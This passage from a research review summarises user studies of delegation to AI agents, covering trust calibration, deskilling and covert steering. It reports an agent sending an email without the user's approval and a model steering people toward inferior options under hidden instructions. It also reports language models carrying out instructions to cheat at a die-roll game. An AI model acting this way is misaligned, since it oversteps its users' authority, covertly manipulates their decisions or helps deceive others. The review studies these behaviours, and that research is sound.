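The study can't show how risk affects trust. Nine people in a pilot rated how risky the tasks seemed, and all three tasks with flawed plans came from the riskier group. Any difference between the two sets of tasks could therefore come from the risk, the plan or both.

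### Learning from an AI's mistakes

Six tasks give people little chance to learn how good an agent is. To study that learning, Biswas and colleagues gave 240 people ten questions in each of three areas, in random order, and told them after every question whether the AI had been right. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Before each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer. Afterwards they estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

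People partly carried over their estimates of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every ten points higher someone's estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate on the next was about three points higher, or four in a simpler statistical model. If two people finished the picture questions believing that the AI was right 90% and 60% of the time, they would start the grammar questions about nine points apart, even though both would be using the same AI.

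Some of this could reflect temperament, since optimists may give high estimates throughout. But the researchers randomised the task order, and the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted people's first estimate on the next in a statistical model that left out their earlier estimates. So experience with the AI seems to have shifted their expectations.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. If systems that do well on one task tend to do well on others, good performance on pictures is some evidence of ability in grammar. Carry-over becomes harmful when an AI is much better at some tasks than others, as was true here by design and of OpenAI's coding agents in practice.

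Within a task, people learned in the right direction but slowly. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In this setting, the change in someone's estimate after each answer should be

(f − m) / (n₀ + t)

Here m is the current estimate, f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers seen so far, including this one. The quantity n₀ measures how firmly the person held their first estimate, as a number of imaginary earlier answers. The researchers worked it out by asking people in advance how one right or wrong answer would change their minds.

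Under the formula, someone who starts at 60% with an n₀ of 9 and then sees the AI fail should lower their estimate by 0.6/10, or six points, to 54%. Participants moved about half as far, so this person would typically drop only to about 57%. The true shortfall may be smaller, because people's answers to the hypothetical questions were noisy and this noise lowers the measured rate. Many answers also failed the researchers' strictest consistency checks, although looser checks gave similar results.

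People acted on these estimates, so an outdated estimate leads them to hand over the wrong tasks. In a model that included both belief in the AI and self-confidence, belief in the AI that was 20 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 47%, while self-confidence that was 20 points higher lowered them by about 27%. Someone who would otherwise delegate half the time would do so about 59% of the time with the higher belief in the AI, and about 42% of the time with the higher self-confidence.

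Experts in a live competition learned rather better. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents. Before each round or game, a team picked two agents, which it knew only by nicknames such as "Magicarp". In the first phase of play, any human or agent could interrupt a question to answer it. If the answer was wrong, the team lost five points and its chance at the question. Teams could mute an agent to stop it from interrupting for the rest of the game.

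Leaving an agent unmuted is delegation in a strict sense, because the team lets it answer without seeing the answer first. During one question, an agent interrupted with "Willy Wonka", stating 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent at once. The study's 387 delegation decisions are all the recorded responses in this phase, each with a note of which agents were muted. Teams actively muted an agent about 150 times.

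Gor and colleagues estimate that muting agents raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, and that teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every question and answer in advance. By that standard, 73% of mutings came too late and 18% too early. Some lateness is unavoidable, since a team can't know that an agent is weak until it has made mistakes. The early mutings were further off, by almost ten questions on average in a twenty-question game, and teams lost any points the agent would have gone on to win.

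Teams also learned which agents to pick. In the in-person tournament, the order in which they chose agents correlated fairly well with the agents' performance (0.76). Online the correlation was 0.57, which could be chance with only eight agents. When a team's two agents disagreed, the share of times it sided with the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds, though the questions changed too. These players knew their subject and saw results within minutes. A person who asks an agent to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city may have neither advantage.

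### Accepting and rejecting an answer

The second phase of the quiz tested what people do when they can see the AI's answer. Each team agreed on its own answer, saw an answer, a stated confidence and an explanation from each of its two agents, and then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two agents would have given 77.6%, so people and agents together did better than either did alone.

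The reported error rates are low, but each has a different base.

| Rate | Decisions it covers | What counts as an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.9% (underreliance) | 998 in which the team was wrong at first and the right answer appeared somewhere in an agent's output | The team kept its wrong answer |
| 1.7% (overreliance) | 666 in which the team was right at first | The team switched to an agent's wrong answer |
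| 64.5% (underreliance after agreement) | 31 in which one agent agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one | The team kept its wrong answer |

These figures come from a May 2026 draft. The version that Gor and colleagues published in July gives 3.7%, 1.5% and 60.7%. The draft's counts need some caution. A team can't be both right and wrong at first, but the groups behind the first two figures add up to 1,664 decisions, more than the total of 1,440.

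Easy cases account for much of the low underreliance rate. In 820 of the 998 decisions, the team had no answer or wasn't sure of it, so taking the agent's answer meant giving up very little. Those teams failed to switch 1.1% of the time, while teams that were confident in a wrong answer kept it 16.9% of the time. The 31 cases in the last row made up only 3% of the opportunities but contributed about 20 errors, roughly half of all the underreliance in the study. When one agent agreed with a mistaken team, the team usually disregarded the other agent.

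The 1.7% for overreliance is diluted in a similar way, because in at least 359 of the 666 decisions both agents had given the same right answer as the team and could not have misled it. In the 62 decisions where neither agent supported the team's right answer, the team abandoned it eight times (12.9%). Eight errors are too few for a precise rate but enough to suggest a real risk that teams will give up a right answer when neither agent supports it.

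The overreliance figure also leaves out the most common way teams accepted wrong answers. Teams were unsure or had no answer in about half of all decisions, and they took an agent's answer in 96.3% of those cases. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, so the team probably accepted a wrong answer about one time in four. Accepting the agent's answer was sensible in the quiz, because the rules for this phase penalised wrong interruptions but not wrong answers. But when an agent is making a payment or sending a message, doing nothing is often better than doing the wrong thing.

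Teams had few good clues about which answer to accept. When they disagreed with an agent, relying on stated confidence would have been little better than guessing. Teams most often adopted an answer because the two agents agreed on it, and this worked well for them. But many of the agents used the same few models, and agents that share a model can make the same mistakes.

### Regret over a successful action

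In all these experiments, a good outcome meant a correct result. But people may object even to a correct result if the agent should not have produced it without being asked. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students did five tasks and rated the agent after each one on scales from 1 to 5. A session took about 45 minutes, including surveys before and after the tasks.

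| Task | Perceived success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least on the email task and were far keener for it to ask before acting. The researchers had designed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, but students treated it much like the search for a deadline, so stakes alone don't explain this. Pochampally and colleagues think the difference is that an email reaches another person and can't be taken back. With the assignment, the agent only named the right file, and the student could check it before submitting.

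All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without their authorisation. They distinguish it from the disappointment people feel when a system makes an error, and from the confusion pilots have felt when an autopilot did something correct but unexpected. Eight students showed a milder form of delegation regret in the scheduling task, when they were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

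Whether the email was unauthorised is debatable. The written task told students to have the agent draft and send it, and one student admitted asking for exactly that but still thought the agent should have paused for a review. Students seem to have meant "send it once I've seen it". If so, the agent followed the words of the request but missed a condition people take for granted when they ask an assistant to write for them. Delegation regret would then come partly from how people phrase requests, and could occur even when an agent does exactly what it is told.

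The evidence for the regret is fairly weak. The researchers didn't ask about it directly but inferred it from written comments on the most confusing or risky part of each task, a prompt that invited students to find fault. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the missing trust may reflect a worse email. And every student did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, just after a harmless file search. The study provides firmer evidence that students strongly wanted to approve the email before it was sent, since the email differed significantly from every other task on that rating. Trials that compare agents with and without a preview are needed to test whether a preview would remove the regret.

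The researchers describe trust as "calibrated per task" in the title of their first finding, but they didn't measure how reliable OpenClaw was on each task, so they can't say whether trust matched reliability. The internship comparison was also a judgement call, with no correct answer to check trust against. Students did adjust their trust to the consequences of an action, which correspond to L, the size of the possible loss, in the rule for deciding when to check. The researchers didn't measure p, the chance that the agent was right.

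This also helps to reconcile the students' behaviour with the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found. A student could form one general impression of OpenClaw, think it equally competent at searching files and writing emails, and still insist on approving the emails. Pochampally and colleagues similarly suggest that people carry over their view of an agent's competence but decide task by task how much freedom to give it. Deciding how much freedom to give an agent seems easier than judging its competence. People can see before the agent starts that sending an email is irreversible, whereas only someone who knew how the agent read its own steps could see the flaw in the currency plan.

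### Small losses, short sessions and better agents

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. He and colleagues paid a bonus of 5p for each good plan or correct result, Biswas and colleagues paid up to £3 in total, and the top quiz teams won between $50 and $150. The students' email went to a test account. Since trust in Lee and See's sense requires some exposure to loss, these participants may have expressed a weaker attitude than they would have about their own savings. Pochampally and colleagues expect real consequences to make delegation regret stronger, which is plausible but untested. How real consequences would affect people's judgment of plans is harder to guess. People might take more care reading a plan for moving their own money, but that wouldn't help if they didn't know the agent's rules.

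The sessions were also short, from about half an hour online to two hours in the tournaments. People can form a first impression in that time, but not the habits that Mitchell and colleagues worry about, such as approving requests without reading them after weeks of use. The two smaller studies, with 20 students and 23 quiz players, had too few people to show how kinds of users differ. The two larger studies relied on online volunteers, who worked with simulated services in one and scripted answers in the other.

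The agents are also out of date. He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when they published, and the quiz agents used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. A current agent would probably avoid many of the mistakes that these participants missed. That would raise calibrated trust scores without making people better at judging when to trust an agent. If five of the six plans had been sound instead of three, a person who trusted every plan would have scored 0.83 instead of 0.50.

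Better agents could make it harder for users to learn to judge when to trust them. If an agent fails on 2% of tasks, independently each time, about 55% of users will see no failure in their first 30 tasks. Those users can't tell from experience that the agent isn't perfect. If they carry their impressions over to other tasks, as Biswas and colleagues' participants did, they will keep some of their confidence in the agent on tasks where it fails far more often.

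## Experiments on who makes the decision

Researchers can measure who makes a judgement call, even though it has no correct answer to score trust against. They randomly set which option an agent favours and check whether people's choices follow. To the extent that they do, the agent is making the decision. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, applied this method to professional data analysts using the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, ran the study.

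### The farm analysis

The researchers asked 50 analysts to advise a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields. About 40% of its members had joined a voluntary advisory service, and the board had to decide whether to extend the service or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity.

The analysts couldn't just compare farms that joined with farms that didn't, because the farms that joined may already have been better run. Correcting for this requires causal inference, the analysts' speciality. It involved four choices before they reached a recommendation, and *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two options for each.

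| Decision | Options | Why either is defensible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Advice that saves fertiliser without raising the harvest counts only under the second |
| Comparison | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | One compares changes over time and assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends; the other compares productivity directly and assumes that the data capture how the groups differ |
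| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | The board may care about the farms that volunteered or about everyone it would be paying for |
| Weighting | Each farm equally, or by production | One describes the typical farm, the other the cooperative's total output |
| Recommendation | Roll out, or discontinue | The estimate may fall near the threshold |

Each of the four analytical choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Since the threshold was only 3 to 4%, these choices could determine whether the service survived.

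For each analyst, the researchers flipped a coin on each of the five decisions to choose which option the agent would favour. They put the result in the agent's hidden instructions, which the German site KIberblick describes in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The agent had to argue for its assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know that the agent had been assigned an option.

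All participants had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But they were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. An agricultural economist might have started with a firm view on yield per hectare.

### What the coin flips changed

On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's assigned side in about 172 of 200 cases (86%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

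Analysts picked an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 points. If no analyst rejected an option just because the agent favoured it, then in about 72% of decisions the same analyst would have chosen differently had the coin flip made the agent favour the other option, and in the remaining 28% the analyst would have made the same choice either way.

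The researchers registered four measures in advance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent's side had no effect.

| Measure | Effect of the agent's side | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option chosen on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
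| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their plan after 17 participants had already started. Registration stops researchers from choosing their measures after seeing the results. Registering late casts little doubt on an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason to be more cautious about a borderline significant result, such as the one for the final recommendation.

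That result is uncertain. By the usual approximation, an estimate of 17 points with a p-value of 0.069 has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +35 points. The agent's side may therefore have had no effect on the final recommendations, or it may have changed about a third of them. The interval for recommending against one's own estimate is wider, from about −5 to +51 points.

The analysts may have lost control of the recommendation even though the agent had only a weak effect at the last step. By then, the four earlier choices had shaped their estimate. If those choices produced a gain of 7%, an agent arguing for discontinuing the service had to argue against the analyst's own figure. Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each recommendation to roll out or discontinue using only the sides the agent had argued for in the four earlier choices. They predicted 82% correctly, compared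 with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis wasn't preregistered, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect, but it is consistent with how the estimate was calculated. A manager who makes the final decision but leaves "the details" to the agent may have very little control over the outcome.

The 86% comes from an agent instructed to advocate. People might follow an ordinary agent less, since it might lay out both options or mention its preference only once. But ordinary agents do have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it any sides, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In the experiment, coin flips assigned the agent's sides, so different analysts got different advice. In normal use, analysts at a hundred organisations would mostly get the same advice, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.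 The researchers call this a false consensus, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

### Persuaded, or going along

The analysts may have followed the agent because its arguments convinced them. The agent made an honest case for a defensible option, and it is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing a good argument. Analysts who had already taken a side gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The effect was 53 points, so only about 7% gave it up when the agent agreed. People who didn't care which option they used would have had little reason to take a side. Analysts who followed the agent on every decision were also as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

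Other results suggest that many analysts went along with the agent. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. In 77%, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and the researchers suspect that many analysts had no opinion yet. This also means the 60% figure probably comes from a few dozen decisions at most, so it is weak evidence about the typical decision, where the agent faced no opposition.

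When the researchers later asked analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. The arguments may have persuaded these analysts, or the analysts may have gone along with the agent and reused its arguments when asked for a justification. Asking them for the best case against their own choice might have separated the two groups, since analysts who had weighed the options could presumably give one.

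Persuasion offers limited reassurance about human autonomy here because the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. Analysts usually heard only one side, and a coin flip determined which. If an analyst would have found the case for yield per hectare convincing on heads and the case for yield per unit of cost convincing on tails, the reasons were good, but the coin flip, not those reasons, explains why the analyst chose one option over the other.

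Going along with the agent is sometimes sensible. A busy analyst who sees two acceptable methods may let the agent pick one, much as a traveller lets it choose between two similar hotels. But each of the analyst's four choices looked minor at the time, and together they largely settled what the board would hear.

The researchers found that experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not consistently reduce the agent's influence on analysts, though a study of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) provides some evidence that expertise helps. In that study, 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent on a company's data-science hiring test. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but finished less of the task. Such scrutiny finds mistakes, but it might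 not change a judgement call, where there is no mistake to find.

### Felt and actual authorship

After the task, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Only 15% (seven or eight people) mentioned the agent in any of their written justifications. 新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind as saying that the experts copied the AI's advice almost entirely while believing it was their own judgment, which he called classic subliminal manipulation.

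That goes too far, because the agent's arguments weren't subliminal. The analysts could read and dispute them, though they couldn't see that a coin flip had determined which side the agent argued. And only 52% thought of the recommendation as more their own.

The 15% is also weaker evidence of self-deception than it appears. The researchers asked for justifications, and people who justify a statistical method normally describe its merits, not who suggested it. An analyst who took the idea from a colleague would probably not mention the colleague either. Most analysts also remembered accurately which options they had chosen, but their accounts left out how they came to choose them.

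Moreover, the question about ownership was about the final recommendation, which the agent influenced least directly. An analyst could truthfully recall weighing the estimate against the board's threshold and deciding alone. The agent's influence came earlier, when the analyst arrived at an estimate of 7% rather than 2%. People can feel that a decision is their own because they took the last step themselves.

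A similar gap appears without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. Despite the agents' experience, the altered prices shifted their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and attributed their valuations to the property's features and their own professional judgment.

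This limits what researchers and employers can learn by asking. A form requiring analysts to declare how they used AI would show that the agent wrote the code, but probably not that it chose the outcome measure, because the analysts didn't give that as a reason. A reviewer looking for errors wouldn't discover that the agent made this choice either. As Turner points out, an analysis can look sound, with correct code and calculations, and still depend on judgement calls that its author barely considered.

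### The analysts who worked without an agent

Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for analysts using the agent.

These percentages amount to six of 11 analyses and three of 50. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, even with such small numbers. But the randomised trial included only the 50 analysts who had an agent, and the coin flips decided only which options the agent favoured. 新智元 reports that the other 11 chose to work without AI. If so, they may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their work, for instance by being less practised with modern coding tools. The comparison gives reason to think the agent helped, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

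If most of the difference is real, the agent helped the analysts with the parts of the task that had right answers, but they let it make most of the judgement calls. If they stopped using it, they would make those calls themselves, but the coding errors would return too. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest keeping the agent and having it argue both sides or ask for the analyst's view first.

The hiring-test study suggests the opposite about errors. People who handed more of the work to the agent got further through the test, but their solutions were more often invalid. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the earlier one compares people with and without an agent, while the hiring-test study compares people who all had the same agent and used it to different degrees. Its participants also chose how much to delegate, and those who knew least about data science may have delegated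 most.

### Satisfied with a worse result

In the farm trial, the agent was honest and both options were defensible. A company could instead give its assistant an incentive to recommend a bad option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an AI adviser. The decisions included which fitness tracker to buy and how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one option that the researchers designed to be best and three worse ones, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription.

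One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and a third had the same aim plus established techniques of influence. The two steering advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight, a shift of up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 97.5% of participants called the neutral adviser helpful. The figures for the steering advisers were lower, at 86.8% and 78.9%, so participants noticed something, but most were still satisfied.

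People may also fail to notice when an agent is less able. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents buy and sell belongings for them. The agents interviewed them, then posted items, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone again. The company ran four parallel markets and, in two of them, randomly gave people either its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5.

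The stronger agents completed about two more deals per person. They also sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants still rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker model in another, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 the weaker model's. With so few people, that split is too close to even to show whether they could tell the difference.

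The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and the deals in the mixed runs were never carried out, so participants had little reason to study those deals. Still, the experiment offers unusual evidence about which human decisions affect a deal when an agent does all the bargaining. Participants' decisions about price did, but their decisions about tactics apparently didn't. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect. Sellers who gave that instruction did get about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

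### Accepting a wrong answer

In the farm trial, nobody could say an analyst was wrong to agree with the agent. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether people defer as readily when the agent is plainly wrong. It used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes a moment's thought. In a well-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

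Across three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people answered such questions, and some could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made the assistant answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with answering without AI, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed about 93% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones.

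Those two rates show poor resolution, in Lee and See's sense. Participants could have checked any answer to these short questions with simple arithmetic, so lack of expertise doesn't explain the result the way it might with a flawed plan or an unfamiliar city. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even when it misled them.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or deliberation. In an interview in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw contrasts it with cognitive offloading, which is using a tool such as a calculator to assist one's own reasoning.

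The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added immediate feedback and payment for each correct answer. These changed how well people did overall, but wrong answers from the assistant still lowered accuracy. People were more likely to follow the assistant when it was wrong if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a test of reasoning.

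"Surrender" describes a state of mind, but the experiments mostly record behaviour. Someone who thinks about the bat-and-ball problem, reaches the wrong answer of 10 cents and then sees the assistant agree hasn't surrendered anything. Following the assistant may also be sensible. If the first experiment's figures hold at other levels of reliability, access to an assistant improves people's average accuracy whenever it is right more than about 37.5% of the time. At that rate, the expected gain from right answers (0.375 × 25 points) equals the expected loss from wrong ones (0.625 × 15 points). Current models get such puzzles right far more often than that. Although the experiments are good evidence that people rarely check the assistant's answers, they are poor evidence that this makes people worse off on questions like these.

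Help from an AI can also make people catch fewer errors while their average accuracy stays about the same. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, describes a study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 416 people checked an AI's output for errors, bias and unsafe actions, some of them with help from an AI assistant. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% or 64.5% with it, depending on the assistant. But where the AI was wrong, people caught 36.7% of the errors alone and 20.6% with help. With help, they did better where the AI was right, which roughly offset the errors they missed. For someone overseeing an agent, the catch rate matters more than the average, because it is the d in the rule for deciding when to check.

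People also have to decide whether they know enough to answer a question at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. They chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that access to AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence nearly doubled. Showing people the advice had much the same effect as letting them ask for it.

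An AI that is wrong on every question is an extreme case, so the fall in accuracy doesn't predict how people would do with a good one. The fall in "I don't know" responses is more worrying for delegation, because an agent nearly always has a proposal ready, and a user who would otherwise have put off a decision may accept the proposal instead. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people more willing to say "I don't know", but still much less willing than people without AI.

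### Asking for dishonesty without saying so

Half the analysts in the farm trial claimed as their own a recommendation that the agent had helped to settle. People who delegate can also want to benefit from a result without being the one who chose it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people roll a die, report the number and earn more for higher numbers. They can therefore earn more by lying, for example by reporting a six after rolling a two.

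Some participants reported their own rolls. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it:

- Under explicit rules, the participant wrote down what the machine should report for each roll, so a cheat had to spell out the lie.
- With training data, the participant picked a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, and some sets contained inflated numbers.
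- With a goal, the participant set the machine somewhere between accuracy and profit.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When they delegated the reporting to AI, about 75% were honest if they wrote explicit rules, and 12% to 16% were if they only had to set a goal. With training data, the share was between those two levels. The pattern held whether participants had to delegate or could choose to.

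One explanation is that a vague instruction makes cheating feel less like one's own act. Somebody who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "if I roll a two, report a six". Another explanation is that people didn't realise what the machine would do. That seems unlikely in this game, because a machine that reports die rolls can increase profit only by misreporting them, but it is much more plausible in ordinary work. A manager who tells an agent to maximise sales has many honest methods in mind and may not have thought of the dishonest ones. A cynical manager could give the same instruction as a careless one, and neither the agent nor an investigator could easily tell them apart.

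Köbis and colleagues also let people instruct a language model or another person in their own words. Some participants hinted at cheating. One, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". People didn't consistently ask for more cheating from machines than from other people.

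The larger difference was in compliance: most human agents refused instructions to cheat fully, while the language models carried out most such instructions. When someone asks an employee to falsify a report, both people have to be willing. Delegating to a compliant machine removes the need for a willing employee, so dishonesty could rise even if people became no more inclined to cheat.

The researchers reduced the models' compliance by adding prohibitions, especially ones that named the specific misconduct, but they seldom eliminated compliance entirely. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. To name the misconduct, someone also has to foresee it, which is hard when an agent does many kinds of work. And a model's refusal of explicit requests to lie doesn't determine how it will act when given a goal that never mentions lying.

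## Studies of skill and critical thinking after delegation

A person who delegates a task stays in charge of it only if they can check the agent's work and take the task back if necessary. Both require skill. A programmer who can't read the agent's code will catch almost none of its errors. A traveller can go back to booking flights by hand within minutes, but a company whose staff no longer know how to do its accounts can't easily stop using the agent that does them.

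Delegation could leave people without a skill in two ways. They may lose an ability they once had, which researchers call deskilling, or never acquire it because the agent did the work they would have learned from. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that restoring the missing practice is, in principle, a simple remedy for deskilling. Someone who never learned the skill has to start from the beginning and may not know what they lack.

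### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers as they learned Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. They then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

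In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the programmers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap this size would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that chance could easily explain. The assistant still helped people finish, since four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

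The gap was widest on debugging, a skill that people overseeing AI-written code especially need. Programmers working without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those using AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned to debug by fixing those errors. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from AI use.

Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant:

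| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

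The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI. Those who handed over all the code finished two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked only about concepts, but scored 26 points lower. However, people chose how to use the assistant, and stronger programmers may be more inclined to ask about concepts. Each row also has only two to seven people, so the table is more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them.

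The programmers took the quiz right after the tasks, so the study can't show what they knew a month later. They also used a chat assistant, not an agent. Anthropic expects agents to have a larger effect on learning because they leave the user even less to do.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

An experiment with a coding agent suggests the same. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that only helped with syntax and gave generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered questions about their code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular line changed.

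Students with the agent built more accurate games but understood their code much less. With the agent, beginners' games were as accurate as those of more skilled students, but the beginners understood them less. A teacher or employer couldn't have told from the finished game alone who could maintain it. When all the students then had to add features using only the restricted chatbot, the agent group did little better than the other group, despite starting from better code.

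Students who reviewed the agent's changes more carefully tended to understand their code better. The seven who at least sometimes accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who at least sometimes let changes through by typing their next request. The careful reviewers had also scored higher on a coding quiz beforehand (71% against 60%), so part of the gap probably reflects prior skill. Even the careful reviewers understood their code less well than the average student in the chatbot group.

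The study compared using an agent with having to write code, a stricter alternative than most programmers face. The researchers also didn't tell students that questions would follow. Some might have read the code more closely had they known, but people at work often don't know which code they will have to repair later either.

### Asking for answers and asking for help

Similar losses appear in tasks far simpler than programming. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), people practised fractions with or without an AI assistant and then did three more problems alone. In the first experiment, those who had practised with AI solved 57% of the final problems, while the others solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more of the final problems.

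That experiment probably overstated the loss. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weaker participants could pass that test with the AI's help. In a second experiment with 585 people, they screened participants before giving anyone AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipped problems was no longer significant.

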